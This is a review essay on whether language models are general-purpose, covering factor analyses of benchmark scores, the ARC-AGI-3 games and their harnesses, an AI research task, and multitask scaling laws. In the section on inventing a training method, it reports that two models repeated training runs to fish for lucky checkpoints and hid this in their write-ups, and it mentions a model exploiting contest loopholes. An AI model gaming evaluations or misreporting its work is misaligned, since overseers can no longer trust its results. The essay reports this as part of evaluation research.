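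Other collections of scores show the same broad pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that one factor accounted for 75 percent of the variance in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.73 between models' ranks on the benchmarks in its database. The correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two tests of coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. A model's rank on one benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a different kind of benchmark almost as well as its rank on a similar one.

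### Adjusting for size and release date

Large models usually beat small ones at most things, so some of these correlations may only reflect size. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the general factor correlated with the number of parameters at 0.54, or 0.62 as a rank correlation. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined the problem in 4,395 models whose parameters are public. All were tested on 19 sets of reasoning tasks, such as detecting sarcasm and working out which of several people was lying. One factor accounted for 72 percent of the variance the tasks shared.

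Kearns then fitted a curve for each task that predicted a model's score from its number of parameters, and compared the parts of the scores that the curves didn't predict. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so parameter count explains only part of the pattern. The remaining correlation is about as strong as the one psychologists find in people.

Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor is a stand-in for size. When he included size in the analysis and allowed scores to follow an S-shaped curve, he found two main factors, with 41 and 36 percent, instead of the one with 72 percent. But the S-shaped curve without size gave almost the same result, 41 and 37 percent, so adding size can't be what split the dominant factor.

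Companies no longer publish the size of most leading models, so Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, adjusted for release date instead. Zhu used July 2026 scores for 96 configurations (each a model at one setting, such as a particular amount of reasoning effort) on 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work or the use of software tools. The first principal component explained 79.4 percent of the variance. In a three-factor analysis, the largest factor accounted for 74.5 percent of the shared variance before the adjustment and 59.6 percent after. The 95 percent interval for this change runs from a fall of 33 percentage points to a rise of 5, so the effect of date is uncertain in this sample.

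*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) made a similar adjustment for 19 models on five benchmarks. The first component's share fell from 90 to 77 percent, and every correlation stayed positive. Krakauer treats 77 percent as the better estimate of what the tests have in common. Zhu points out that such an adjustment removes more than noise, because later models really are better.

A sample of thousands of models may contain far fewer independent cases, because many public models are lightly modified copies of a few originals. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) stress this in *AI Cartography*, their study of more than 4,000 models. They found that who had submitted a model explained about 9 percent of the variation in scores, more than its architecture did. Ilić and Gignac tried to remove near-copies, cutting their sample from 3,862 models to 591, but in the last step they compared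 only the models' names and sizes.

### One factor, three or eight

Researchers disagree about how many factors accompany the general one. Zhu cites a study by Burnell and colleagues that found three such factors across 29 models, and another by Maimon and colleagues that found eight across 60 models. The studies used different tests, and the count also depends on the rule for deciding which factors are real.

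The Kaiser rule keeps any component whose variance is greater than 1, the variance of a single standardised test. Parallel analysis is usually stricter in small samples. The researcher generates many random tables with the same number of rows and columns as the real data, and keeps a component only if its variance is larger than that of the corresponding component in 95 percent of them. In Krakauer's data for nine models on six benchmarks, the second component had a variance of 1.49, which was enough to pass the Kaiser rule but below the 1.92 threshold for parallel analysis. The data therefore have two components under the Kaiser rule but only one under parallel analysis.

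A larger sample can reveal weaker factors, because random tables with many rows contain fewer accidental correlations. Parallel analysis kept one factor in Zhu's 96 configurations and five in Kearns's 4,395 models. An analysis that finds only one factor may have too little data to detect others.

Zhu also ran a test that avoids counting, in which he hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. For the four work-related benchmarks, a plain average of the other scores explained 77 percent of the variance, and three factors explained 81 percent. This improvement was small but unlikely to be due to chance, and a similar one appeared for the other eight benchmarks. When Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, the plain average did better than the three factors, although those methods were less accurate overall. Each prediction also relied on other models'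 results on the hidden benchmark, so the method can estimate how a model compares with others on a task they have already been tested on, but not how well models will do on a task that none has been tested on.

Hardy and colleagues compared six possible structures and preferred one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. A structure with no general factor predicted held-out answers almost as well, with an average error of 0.22 instead of 0.21, but it did not reproduce the correlations between benchmarks. They also found that increasing model size did not help uniformly and that progress on one benchmark could go with worse results on another, both of which are compatible with a strong general factor.

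### The claimed decline of the general factor

Krakauer argues that the general factor rose while companies were building larger models in much the same way, and fell when they began to specialise. The fall came as companies released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. He divided the models into four periods and calculated the first component for each, using benchmarks of general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

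| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From late September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The fall from 92 to 64 percent is hard to interpret because the last period has only four models, and with so few, unrelated scores often correlate by chance. If four models had purely random scores on four tests, the first component would account for about 60 percent of the variance on average. The 64 percent is therefore no evidence that a general factor either survived or weakened in the last period. Krakauer acknowledges that the last period has too little data for a significance test. When he pooled the models and added them one at a time in order of release, the share stayed above 90 percent throughout.

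Krakauer has a better case for a smaller decline. On five benchmarks, the share fell from 92 percent in the second period to 77 percent in the third, with seven models in each. He attributes this to real differences between the companies' models, since each period is too short for general progress to inflate the correlations much. But seven models is a very small sample, and tests that have become too easy can also weaken correlations, because scores bunched near the top leave little variation to compare.

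Krakauer also reports that, after he removed the first component from the five benchmark scores, the average correlation between the remainders was −0.24. He concludes that gains in one skill come at the expense of others, which would suggest specialisation, but arithmetic alone nearly guarantees this figure. The component weighted the five benchmarks almost equally, so removing it is roughly the same as subtracting each model's average from its scores. The five remainders then add up to about zero, so a model that is above its average on one test has to be below it on others. If the remainders vary by similar amounts, their average correlation must be about −0.25.

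The individual correlations are more informative, because this arithmetic does not determine which pairs stay positively correlated. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53). This hints at two groups of abilities beneath the general factor, although the evidence comes from only 19 models.

### A bundle of unrelated programs

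A general factor in the scores does not by itself show that the systems have a general mechanism. Each system in the first table could consist of a chess engine, a translator and a scan reader, written by different teams and sharing no code or training data. Suppose company A spent £1 million on each program, B £2 million, C £3 million and D £4 million, and the money improved all three. The first component would still account for 97 percent of the variance, although no system would contain anything general or be able to do other tasks, such as making a seating plan for a wedding.

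The same thing happens with more programs and noisier scores. Suppose many companies each sell a bundle of 19 unrelated programs. The quality of each program correlates with the company's budget at 0.8, and the remaining variation is luck that affects each program separately. Any two programs then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, the average that Kearns found. The first component accounts for 66 percent of the variance.

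Adjusting for budget would remove all the correlations. But suppose a researcher knows only how many programmers each company employs, and that this number captures half of the variation in budgets. Budget explains 64 percent of each program's variance, and luck explains the other 36 percent. Adjusting for the number of programmers removes half of the budget's share, leaving 32 points. The remaining correlation is 32/(32 + 36), or 0.47, close to Kearns's 0.48. A correlation left over after an imperfect adjustment therefore cannot rule out that language models are bundles, though this does not show that they are. The number of parameters is an imperfect measure of what a company puts into a model, because it leaves out the quality of the data and much of the training effort.

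Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* makes a similar argument. It contrasts a "deep" world, where a single ability governs performance on very different tasks, with a "contingent" one, where developers have to work on each ability separately and do so because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

Factors other than budgets could also make unrelated abilities rise together. Newer models benefit from several years of improvements, so a sample from 2019 to 2025 will show high correlations on almost any pair of tests. Companies also train their models on much the same text from the internet. A model that learns more of it will know more medicine and more history, even if neither subject helps with the other. Companies also know which benchmarks their customers and rivals watch. If a company prepares its next model for all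 of them, the scores will rise together whether or not preparing for one helps with another.

One important difference between language models and the boxes is that a language model uses a single network for every task. Epoch AI notes that early language models, trained only to predict text, overtook specialised programs on many language tasks. This is better evidence for a shared ability than any correlation, because the developers had not worked on each task separately. Such evidence comes from knowing how developers built a system, which a table of scores does not show.

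### Changing one ability at a time

An experiment could separate the explanations by changing one ability and measuring the rest. A researcher might train a model further on chess problems and test it before and after on translation, medicine and programming. If the model works like a bundle, only its chess will improve. If Thomson's account is right, the gains should spread to tests that draw on some of the same small skills, such as other board games. A single general mechanism would produce gains on nearly every test, with the largest on those most closely tied to the general factor. The researcher would also need a second copy of the model, trained for equally long on something else, because further training can itself raise or lower scores. A similar test would be to disable one ability and measure which other scores fall.

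In *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, Federiakin (2025) explains why psychologists want this kind of evidence. According to the causal theory of measurement, a test measures a trait only if the trait causes the scores, as the length of a table causes the reading on a ruler. Testers therefore have to rule out other causes. Benchmark makers more often try to collect enough questions to represent an ability, but people can use an ability such as reasoning in endlessly many situations, so no collection can cover them all.

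Companies' choices about what to train their models for provide a rough substitute for an experiment. When Epoch AI analysed its scores in 2025, the first component explained about half the variance, and a much weaker second one was borderline significant. Models that scored highly on the second component were good at using software over many steps and relatively poor at vision and difficult mathematics. Most of them were versions of Claude, made by Anthropic, which had concentrated on programming agents. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world, since the extra work on agents had not made the models exceptional at mathematics. But Anthropic's models differ from their rivals in many other ways, so nobody can tell which difference produced the pattern.

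Epoch AI also suggests testing models on something unusual that their developers have not aimed at, and checking whether the results follow the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues came close to this with three tests that psychologists use on people. The average score across all three correlated with ordinary benchmarks at 0.86, but one test, a set of Raven's puzzles presented as images, correlated at only 0.09. At most ten models were tested, so neither figure is precise, and the image puzzles may have measured image perception more than reasoning. Choosing a suitable test is also difficult, because people outside the laboratories rarely know what a model was trained on and so cannot be sure which tasks are unusual for it.

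## How current models do on unfamiliar tasks

The most direct way to tell a general-purpose system from a multi-purpose one is to give it tasks its makers did not prepare it for. A system may succeed at one such task only because it resembles a task the system was prepared for, but success on many unrelated ones would be hard to explain unless the system were general-purpose to some degree.

Unfamiliar tasks are hard to find because language models train on most public text. Casares, Loe and colleagues (2022) complained in *How General-Purpose Is a Language Model?* that researchers who reported success on tasks the models weren't trained for usually picked the tasks that worked, used the best prompts, and overlooked nonsense that followed a correct answer. After studying how GPT-3 performed when people prompted it directly, they judged it far from general-purpose.

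Keeping test puzzles secret stops a model from memorising the answers, but the model can still practise on similar puzzles. Chollet's ARC puzzles ask for the rule that turns one coloured grid into another, and the puzzles used for official scores are secret. But a company can have a model invent similar puzzles and try to solve them, check the solutions with a program, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these, few secret puzzles are of a kind the model hasn't practised. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs the tests, believes that something like this has happened, whether or not anyone intended it. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) quotes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on one puzzle. The prompt showed the grids as numbers and did not mention ARC or its colours, yet the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC assigns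 to those numbers.

### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the foundation released a new test, ARC-AGI-3, made of games instead of puzzles. Each game is played on a 64-by-64 grid. The player can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move, and sees how the grid changes. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Suppose one key moves a small square and a bar at the edge shrinks with every move. The player has to work out that the bar shows how many moves are left, find what refills it, and discover where the square has to go.

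The designers avoided letters, numbers, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green for "go", so that general knowledge would help little. They also required each game to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. They treated two games as probably too alike if a single program could solve both and was at most half the length of two separate solutions combined. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them completed on their first attempt. It published 25 games as a demonstration, and keeps 55 for testing companies' models and another 55 for a competition.

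The score depends on how many actions a player needs. Thinking is free, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between moves. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a, the model scores (h/a)² for that level, up to a maximum of 1.15. The baseline is roughly the median for people who completed the level. Later levels count for more, and *Schema* (2026) sets out the formula for a game with L levels of which the model completes the first k:

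score = the smaller of Σl / T and Σ l · min(1.15, (h/a)²) / T

Both sums run over the completed levels, from l = 1 to k, and T is 1 + 2 + … + L. The first term stops a model from making up for unfinished levels by being very quick on the others. Here is how a model might do on a game with five levels, where T is 15.

| Level | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
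| 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 40 | not completed | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 4.90 |

The model completes four of the five levels, but its score is 4.90/15, or 33 percent. A model that finished every level in twice the baseline number of actions would score 25 percent, so a model can work out the games and still score low.

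A score of 100 percent is also well above what an average person achieves, because the baseline leaves out everyone who failed the level. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games.

### From under 1 percent to 100 percent

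When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. Some of the gap between models and people may have come from how the grids were presented. People see a picture, while models receive each grid as text and have to keep track of 4,096 cells. *DiG-bench* (2026) imitated the logic of five ARC-AGI-3 games in text games, where people no longer needed fewer steps than models. The imitation was imperfect because some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial.

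Scores then rose rapidly. The table shows results on the games reserved for testing companies' models. The standard harness is the foundation's minimal software, and the adapted harness uses memory features designed by the model's maker.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
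| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | – | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | – | 100% |

The scores for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*. *Results* does not label the harness, but it lists GPT-6 at 99.95 percent, which matches Astra's score with an adapted harness, not its standard one. The two November scores probably also come from adapted harnesses.

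With the adapted harness and its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize researchers had expected that models able to finish the games would still need more exploration than people, and they now accept that this was wrong. Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, while the human testers cost about $13 per game attempted.

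### What the harness adds

The standard harness lets a model write notes to itself and passes them on to the next move, but the rest of the model's reasoning is lost. The adapted harness also keeps the private reasoning and summarises the record when it gets too long, a step called compaction.

OpenAI's engineers found in July that the test software greatly affected GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. The official software discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When the engineers kept the reasoning and condensed older messages instead of dropping them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced about a sixth as much text. ARC Prize replied that it used one standard set-up to keep comparisons fair, according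 to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. By September, ARC Prize was publishing scores from both kinds of set-up.

With the adapted harness, Astra scored at least 96.7 percent at every reasoning setting, including none, whereas its standard scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent. The harness contains no information about the games and only preserves what the model has already seen and worked out, so the ability to discover the rules must lie in the model. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* therefore draws the wrong conclusion from this gap.

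A harness can also contain its makers' knowledge. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of one game, but on another game the model scored 0 with or without it. Some of the skill in the first game evidently came from the researchers and did not transfer to the second.

ARC Prize maintains that a future AGI should be able to win using only the notes it chooses to keep. The standard harness does test a useful skill, choosing what to write down. But the adapted harness gives a fairer comparison with people, because the human testers did not forget their reasoning after every move. It is also closer to what customers buy, since OpenAI uses the same memory features in its products.

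### Practice on similar games

A more serious doubt is whether the companies trained their models on games like these. The foundation calls this domain-specific overfitting, meaning that a model gets better at ARC-AGI-3 games in general and at nothing else. Keeping the reserved games secret gives limited protection, because a company that knows the format can generate any number of similar games. The foundation also admits in its ARC Prize testing policy that they may leak slightly over time, because testers have to send them to the companies' servers.

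Claude Opus 5 was an early test of this suspicion. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed the model after the format became public and has not explained the jump in its ARC-AGI-3 score. Guanghan Ning tried the model on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games, where it improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this was consistent with training on games of the same genre.

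Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, answered that one bad result on an unusual game could be an isolated failure. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games while scoring far lower overall. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved more broadly on Witness, though by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. He expects progress on interactive puzzles to resemble progress on programming tests, where models first mastered a popular benchmark and then a widening range of harder ones.

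A homemade game offers a little independent evidence. *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* describes a ten-room dungeon that its author, James, wrote from scratch and had used as a private test since April 2026. The main obstacle is a room that rotates when the player turns a crank elsewhere. James reports that Claude Fable 5 had worked out the room in two of three trials but never finished the game. Opus 5 was the first model to finish it, after forming a wrong theory about the crank, testing it and dropping it. No company is likely to have trained a model on James's dungeon, but it is only one game in a very old genre, and he had adjusted his harness the night before.

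Other models show that practice on one kind of task can help little with another. According to ARC Prize, Inkling 2 Small, released in November 2026, scored 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles, but only 2.6 percent on the games, which use the same sort of coloured grid.

If the leading models practised on similar games, their scores are less impressive but still meaningful, because the models had to discover the new rules of each reserved game during play. The models would then be general within a class of small games, but what they can do outside it would remain an open question. Such practice would also weaken the comparison with people. Chollet's definition of intelligence counts all of a system's earlier experience against it, but the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only the actions taken in the game itself, so a model that had played a million similar games could get full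 marks for learning quickly. ARC Prize does not treat Astra's result as proof of AGI, and points out that every game has fixed rules and a definite end.

### Inventing a training method

Research, by contrast, has neither. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which a model had to invent a way of training other models. The researchers chose a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They gave the task to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, no internet access, and an existing method to beat. Each had to propose ideas, program them, run experiments and decide what to try next.

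The researchers measured success as a share of SDPO's improvement over the existing method. For example, if the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, a new method that scored 51.5 would achieve 15 percent of the gain. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent, apparently by borrowing from earlier methods. That figure accounts for how much slower Sol's method made training, and a more generous reading that ignores the slowdown gives 35 percent. Owen and Bye report that Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

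Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model in training). Its final write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all.

Two newer models probably had the SDPO paper in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging its source. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several experiments went badly. In a separate trial, the researchers gave Fable 5 the paper itself. None of these attempts matched the original result.

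This was a single task, and nobody gave human researchers the same budget to see how many would invent something as good. Most would probably fail, because a published success is a demanding standard. The later attempts are therefore more revealing than the first. In those, the models already knew the method and did not need to invent anything, yet they could not reproduce its full benefit. They lacked some of the skill needed to carry an idea through a series of slow, noisy experiments.

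Models have done better where each experiment is quick. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to minimise the time needed to train a program that recognises small photographs. Fable added a new idea to the best existing solution, whereas Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly shortened the training schedule of an older one. The organisers ran each entry 200 times so that a lucky run could not decide the result. But Fable was also very good at exploiting loopholes in the rules.

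### Success on hard tasks and failure on easy ones

GPT-5.6 Sol is an example of how uneven a model's abilities can be. By July 2026 it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, as OpenAI notes in its article on the model's poor ARC-AGI-3 score. But in the official run, the model scored 7.8 percent on games that many people finish in under ten minutes. Much of that failure came from lost memory, though even with its memory restored, the model scored below the estimated human average on the public games.

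More capable models still show this pattern. In November 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models' attempts at tasks from Epoch AI's own office. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, including the two models with the highest scores on its index of general capability. One of those two, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 that month.

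Computer scientist Andrew Ng attributes this unevenness to how companies improve their models. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, he agrees that language models are far more general than programs that play chess or predict house prices, because they learned from the whole public web. But he says that source is nearly used up and progress since then has been piecemeal. To improve a model in one area of finance or in a particular programming language, engineers collect or generate relevant data and clean it. To teach it to use a web browser, they build simulated websites where it can practise repeatedly. He argues that people can handle a wider range of tasks after far less reading and practice.

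The ARC Prize Foundation takes a similar view in *ARC-AGI-3*, arguing that reasoning models do well where they have enough knowledge of a subject and a program can check their answers during training. Mathematics and programming meet both conditions, but much office work does not meet the second. On this account, what a model was trained on explains strengths and weaknesses that might otherwise look random.

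Ng's account fits both the slow spread from one kind of puzzle to the next and Ning's results with Opus 5. It fits James's dungeon less well, unless practice on other games carried over to it. Ng allows for such carry-over, since he expects models' limited ability to generalise to add to the gains from piecemeal work. The disagreement is about how far each gain spreads, which outsiders can only estimate because they don't know what the companies trained on.

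### Whether unevenness counts against generality

Some uneven performance is evidence only against human-like generality. An example is the unfamiliar mix of strengths and weaknesses that Chilson and Schwitzgebel call "strange intelligence". If GPT-5.6 Sol had failed at the games only because the software erased its reasoning, the failure would not be evidence about the range of tasks it could learn.

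A model is multi-purpose rather than general-purpose in an area if its failures there follow the limits of its training. Suppose an accounting firm asks a model to reconcile two sets of books. The model does this perfectly in the usual layout but makes mistakes when a client lists payments by ship instead of by date. A new trainee might also make mistakes, but could ask what the columns mean and carry on. If the model fails whenever it meets a layout it wasn't trained on, it is only multi-purpose in bookkeeping, even if it can prove theorems.

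The evidence from 2026 shows both kinds of unevenness. The harness results mostly show the first kind, because the models did far better once they could keep their own reasoning. Opus 5's trouble with an unfamiliar combination of rules looks more like the second kind, though it comes from a single game. The work tasks are harder to classify. A model may fail them because they are unfamiliar, because they are long, or because nobody has written down what a good result looks like. A tester could isolate the effect of familiarity by varying only that and keeping a task's length and instructions the same, as with the two sets of books.

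## One network trained on many tasks

Researchers who train their own models can measure how training on one task affects performance on others because, unlike outsiders testing a commercial model, they choose the training data. For example, they can train one network on French and another on the same French plus some Spanish, then compare how well the two predict French. If the second network does better, there has been transfer from Spanish to French, and if it does worse, there has been interference.

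Goldfeder and colleagues accept that related tasks can help each other, but argue that unrelated ones mostly interfere, because they compete for space in the network and pull its parameters in conflicting directions. They think a system that folds both proteins and laundry, for example, is very unlikely to beat a specialist at either task.

### Turning pictures, speech and movements into tokens

To train one network on several kinds of data, engineers usually convert all of it into sequences of tokens, which are numbered items from a fixed list. For text, each common word or word fragment has a number. For images, a separate program divides the picture into small squares and replaces each one with the closest match from a list of patterns. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023) turned each picture into 1,024 tokens from a list of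 8,192, and each second of speech into 50 tokens from a list of 2,000.

Robot movements are easier to convert into tokens. Suppose a gripper can move up to 10 centimetres left or right. An engineer can divide that range into 200 one-millimetre steps and number them from the left, so that a move of 3 centimetres to the right becomes token 130. A training example might contain tokens for a camera image, for the instruction "put the cup on the shelf", and for the movements a person made when steering the robot through the task. The network learns to predict each token from those before it. To run the robot, software gives the network a new image and instruction, then converts the movement tokens it predicts into motor commands.

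Converting data into tokens loses some detail. When Aghajanyan and colleagues converted photographs into tokens and back, an object recognition program was about two percentage points less accurate on the results. For one set of recordings, a speech recogniser's error rate rose from 3.6 to 9.1 percent. A network trained on tokens may therefore be unable to do a task that depends on fine detail, however well it learns.

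### One architecture, one set of parameters, one procedure

The claim that one network can do everything can mean any of three things. The weakest version is that one architecture, or network design, suits every task. Aghajanyan and colleagues trained separate networks of the same design on text, computer code, images, speech and written descriptions of molecules. This supports the claim about architecture, but each network had its own parameters and handled only one kind of data.

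A stronger claim is that one set of parameters can serve every task. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt this, and the only way to test it is to train one network on several tasks together.

The remaining claim is that one training procedure, such as predicting the next token, works for everything. A network can use the same parameters for several kinds of data even if it is trained on them with different procedures. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a single network on text, images and video using two procedures. For text it predicted the next token, and for images it learned to remove noise that the researchers had added, a method called diffusion. The network also had some separate parameters for text and images. But it needed no third procedure for navigation, because Tong and colleagues wrote each movement as numbers in the text.

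DeepMind's Gato, which Scott Reed and colleagues described in *A Generalist Agent* (2022), was an early attempt to train one network on many kinds of task. It was a transformer with about 1.2 billion parameters that learned 604 tasks by predicting tokens. It could play Atari games, caption photographs, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. On more than 450 of the tasks, it reached at least half of an expert's score.

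Most of Gato's game and control data came from recordings of specialist programs, so it largely learned to imitate specialists at tasks its makers had chosen. This training made Gato a multi-purpose system. Reed and colleagues also kept four tasks out of the training data, then gave Gato a few demonstrations of each. Its earlier training helped with some of them but not with an Atari boxing game, perhaps because the game looked so different from the rest of the data.

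### Two tasks and one shared parameter

A tiny network shows how both transfer and interference can arise. Suppose it has a single parameter, w, and two tasks. Task A's error is (w − 3)², which is smallest at w = 3, and task B's error is (w − 1)², which is smallest at w = 1. Training starts at w = 0 and changes w in small steps to reduce the total error.

| w | Error on A | Error on B | A pulls w | B pulls w |
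|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1 | up | up |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | up | not at all |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | up | down, equally hard |

Until w reaches 1, both tasks move it in the same direction, so training on either one improves the other. After that, increasing w improves A but makes B worse. Training stops at 2, where the two tasks push w equally in opposite directions. B's error is then back to where it started, and w never reaches the best value for A. Two separate networks with one parameter each would both have reached zero error.

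Something similar can happen when a model learns English and French. "Table" can mean a piece of furniture in both languages, so a parameter that links it to chairs helps with both. But "chat" means a conversation in English and a cat in French, so a parameter that links it to animals helps with French and hurts with English. A network with more parameters has room to learn that the meaning of "chat" depends on the surrounding language, whereas a very small one may have to trade accuracy in one language for accuracy in the other. A network's room for such distinctions is called its capacity.

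Sharing can also make estimates more accurate. If two tasks need the same value of w and each has only ten unreliable examples, training on all twenty will usually give a better estimate. A task with ten million examples gains much less from another task's data. Transfer is therefore likely to matter most when data is scarce, while interference is likely to be a bigger problem when the network has little capacity.

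Aghajanyan and colleagues saw signs of such competition during training. As one 2.7-billion-parameter network learned speech and text, its speech predictions stopped improving for about 15,000 steps, although the average over both kept improving smoothly. Larger networks stalled less often.

### A scaling law for two kinds of data

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Loss measures how badly the model predicts, so lower is better. For a model trained on one kind of data, j, Aghajanyan and colleagues used a standard formula:

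L(N, Dⱼ) = Eⱼ + Aⱼ / N^αⱼ + Bⱼ / Dⱼ^βⱼ

N is the number of parameters and Dⱼ is the number of training tokens. Eⱼ is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became, because text and speech are not perfectly predictable. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little data. The researchers estimate Aⱼ, Bⱼ and the two exponents from the training runs.

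For a model trained on equal amounts of two kinds of data, i and j, they start with the average loss of two separate models and add an adjustment:

L(N, Dᵢ, Dⱼ) = ½[L(N, Dᵢ) + L(N, Dⱼ)] − Cᵢⱼ + Aᵢⱼ / N^αᵢⱼ + Bᵢⱼ / (Dᵢ + Dⱼ)^βᵢⱼ

Cᵢⱼ is the maximum benefit of training on both kinds of data together, which comes from what they have in common. The next term is the penalty for sharing a limited number of parameters between them, and it shrinks as the model grows. The last term is the penalty for learning both from limited data, and it shrinks as the amount of data grows. The joint model beats the average of the separate ones when Cᵢⱼ is larger than the sum of the two penalties.

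The paper gives no values for the pairs, so these are invented. Suppose C is 0.20, the penalty for sharing parameters is 40 / N^0.25, and the amount of data is fixed so that the last term is always 0.05.

| Parameters | Average of separate models | Benefit (C) | Cost of sharing parameters | Cost of limited data | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.20 | −0.20 | +0.40 | +0.05 | 3.45 |
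| 1.6 billion | 2.80 | −0.20 | +0.20 | +0.05 | 2.85 |
| 25.6 billion | 2.60 | −0.20 | +0.10 | +0.05 | 2.55 |

Training one model on both kinds of data gives worse results than training separate models at the small and medium sizes, and better results at the large size. The effect reverses at about 5 billion parameters, where the penalties add up to exactly 0.20. The comparison favours the separate models, because each has as many parameters as the whole joint model.

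Aghajanyan and colleagues tested the law on speech and text. They fitted it to models with at most 6.7 billion parameters and predicted that training on both would start to improve performance, rather than reduce it, at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. They then trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, and it outperformed the separate models. The predicted size was well beyond those they had studied, but they tested the prediction on only one pair of data types.

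Part of what the formula seems to show is also built into it. If C is above zero, the costs must eventually fall below it, so mutual help is certain at some size. Researchers can therefore fit the formula to estimate where the change should come, but they can't use the fit to test whether it must come. And because the law predicts an average, speech could improve while text gets worse without the average revealing it.

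### Adding languages

The largest test with languages is *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025), which reports 774 training experiments on models with up to 8 billion parameters. It measures transfer by how much training a model needs to reach a given loss. Suppose a model trained only on Swahili reaches that loss after 42 billion tokens. A model trained half on Swahili and half on English will have been trained on that much Swahili after 84 billion tokens, so English has helped if the model reaches the loss sooner than that and interfered if it takes longer.

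On this measure, the languages in an average pair interfered with each other. Pairs that share a writing system interfered less, averaging −0.23 compared with −0.39 for the rest, where zero means no effect. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. Help often went only one way. Related languages such as French and Spanish tended to help each other about equally, but across all pairs, how much one language helped another barely predicted how much it was helped in return.

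A second formula covers models that learn many languages:

L = L∞ + A · K^φ / N^α + B · K^ψ / D^β

K is the number of languages and D is the number of tokens in the language being tested. Longpre and colleagues estimate φ at 0.11, which is positive, so each added language increases the loss from limited capacity. They estimate ψ at −0.04, so each added language slightly reduces the data every other language needs. Adding a language therefore causes both interference and transfer, which appear in different terms of the formula.

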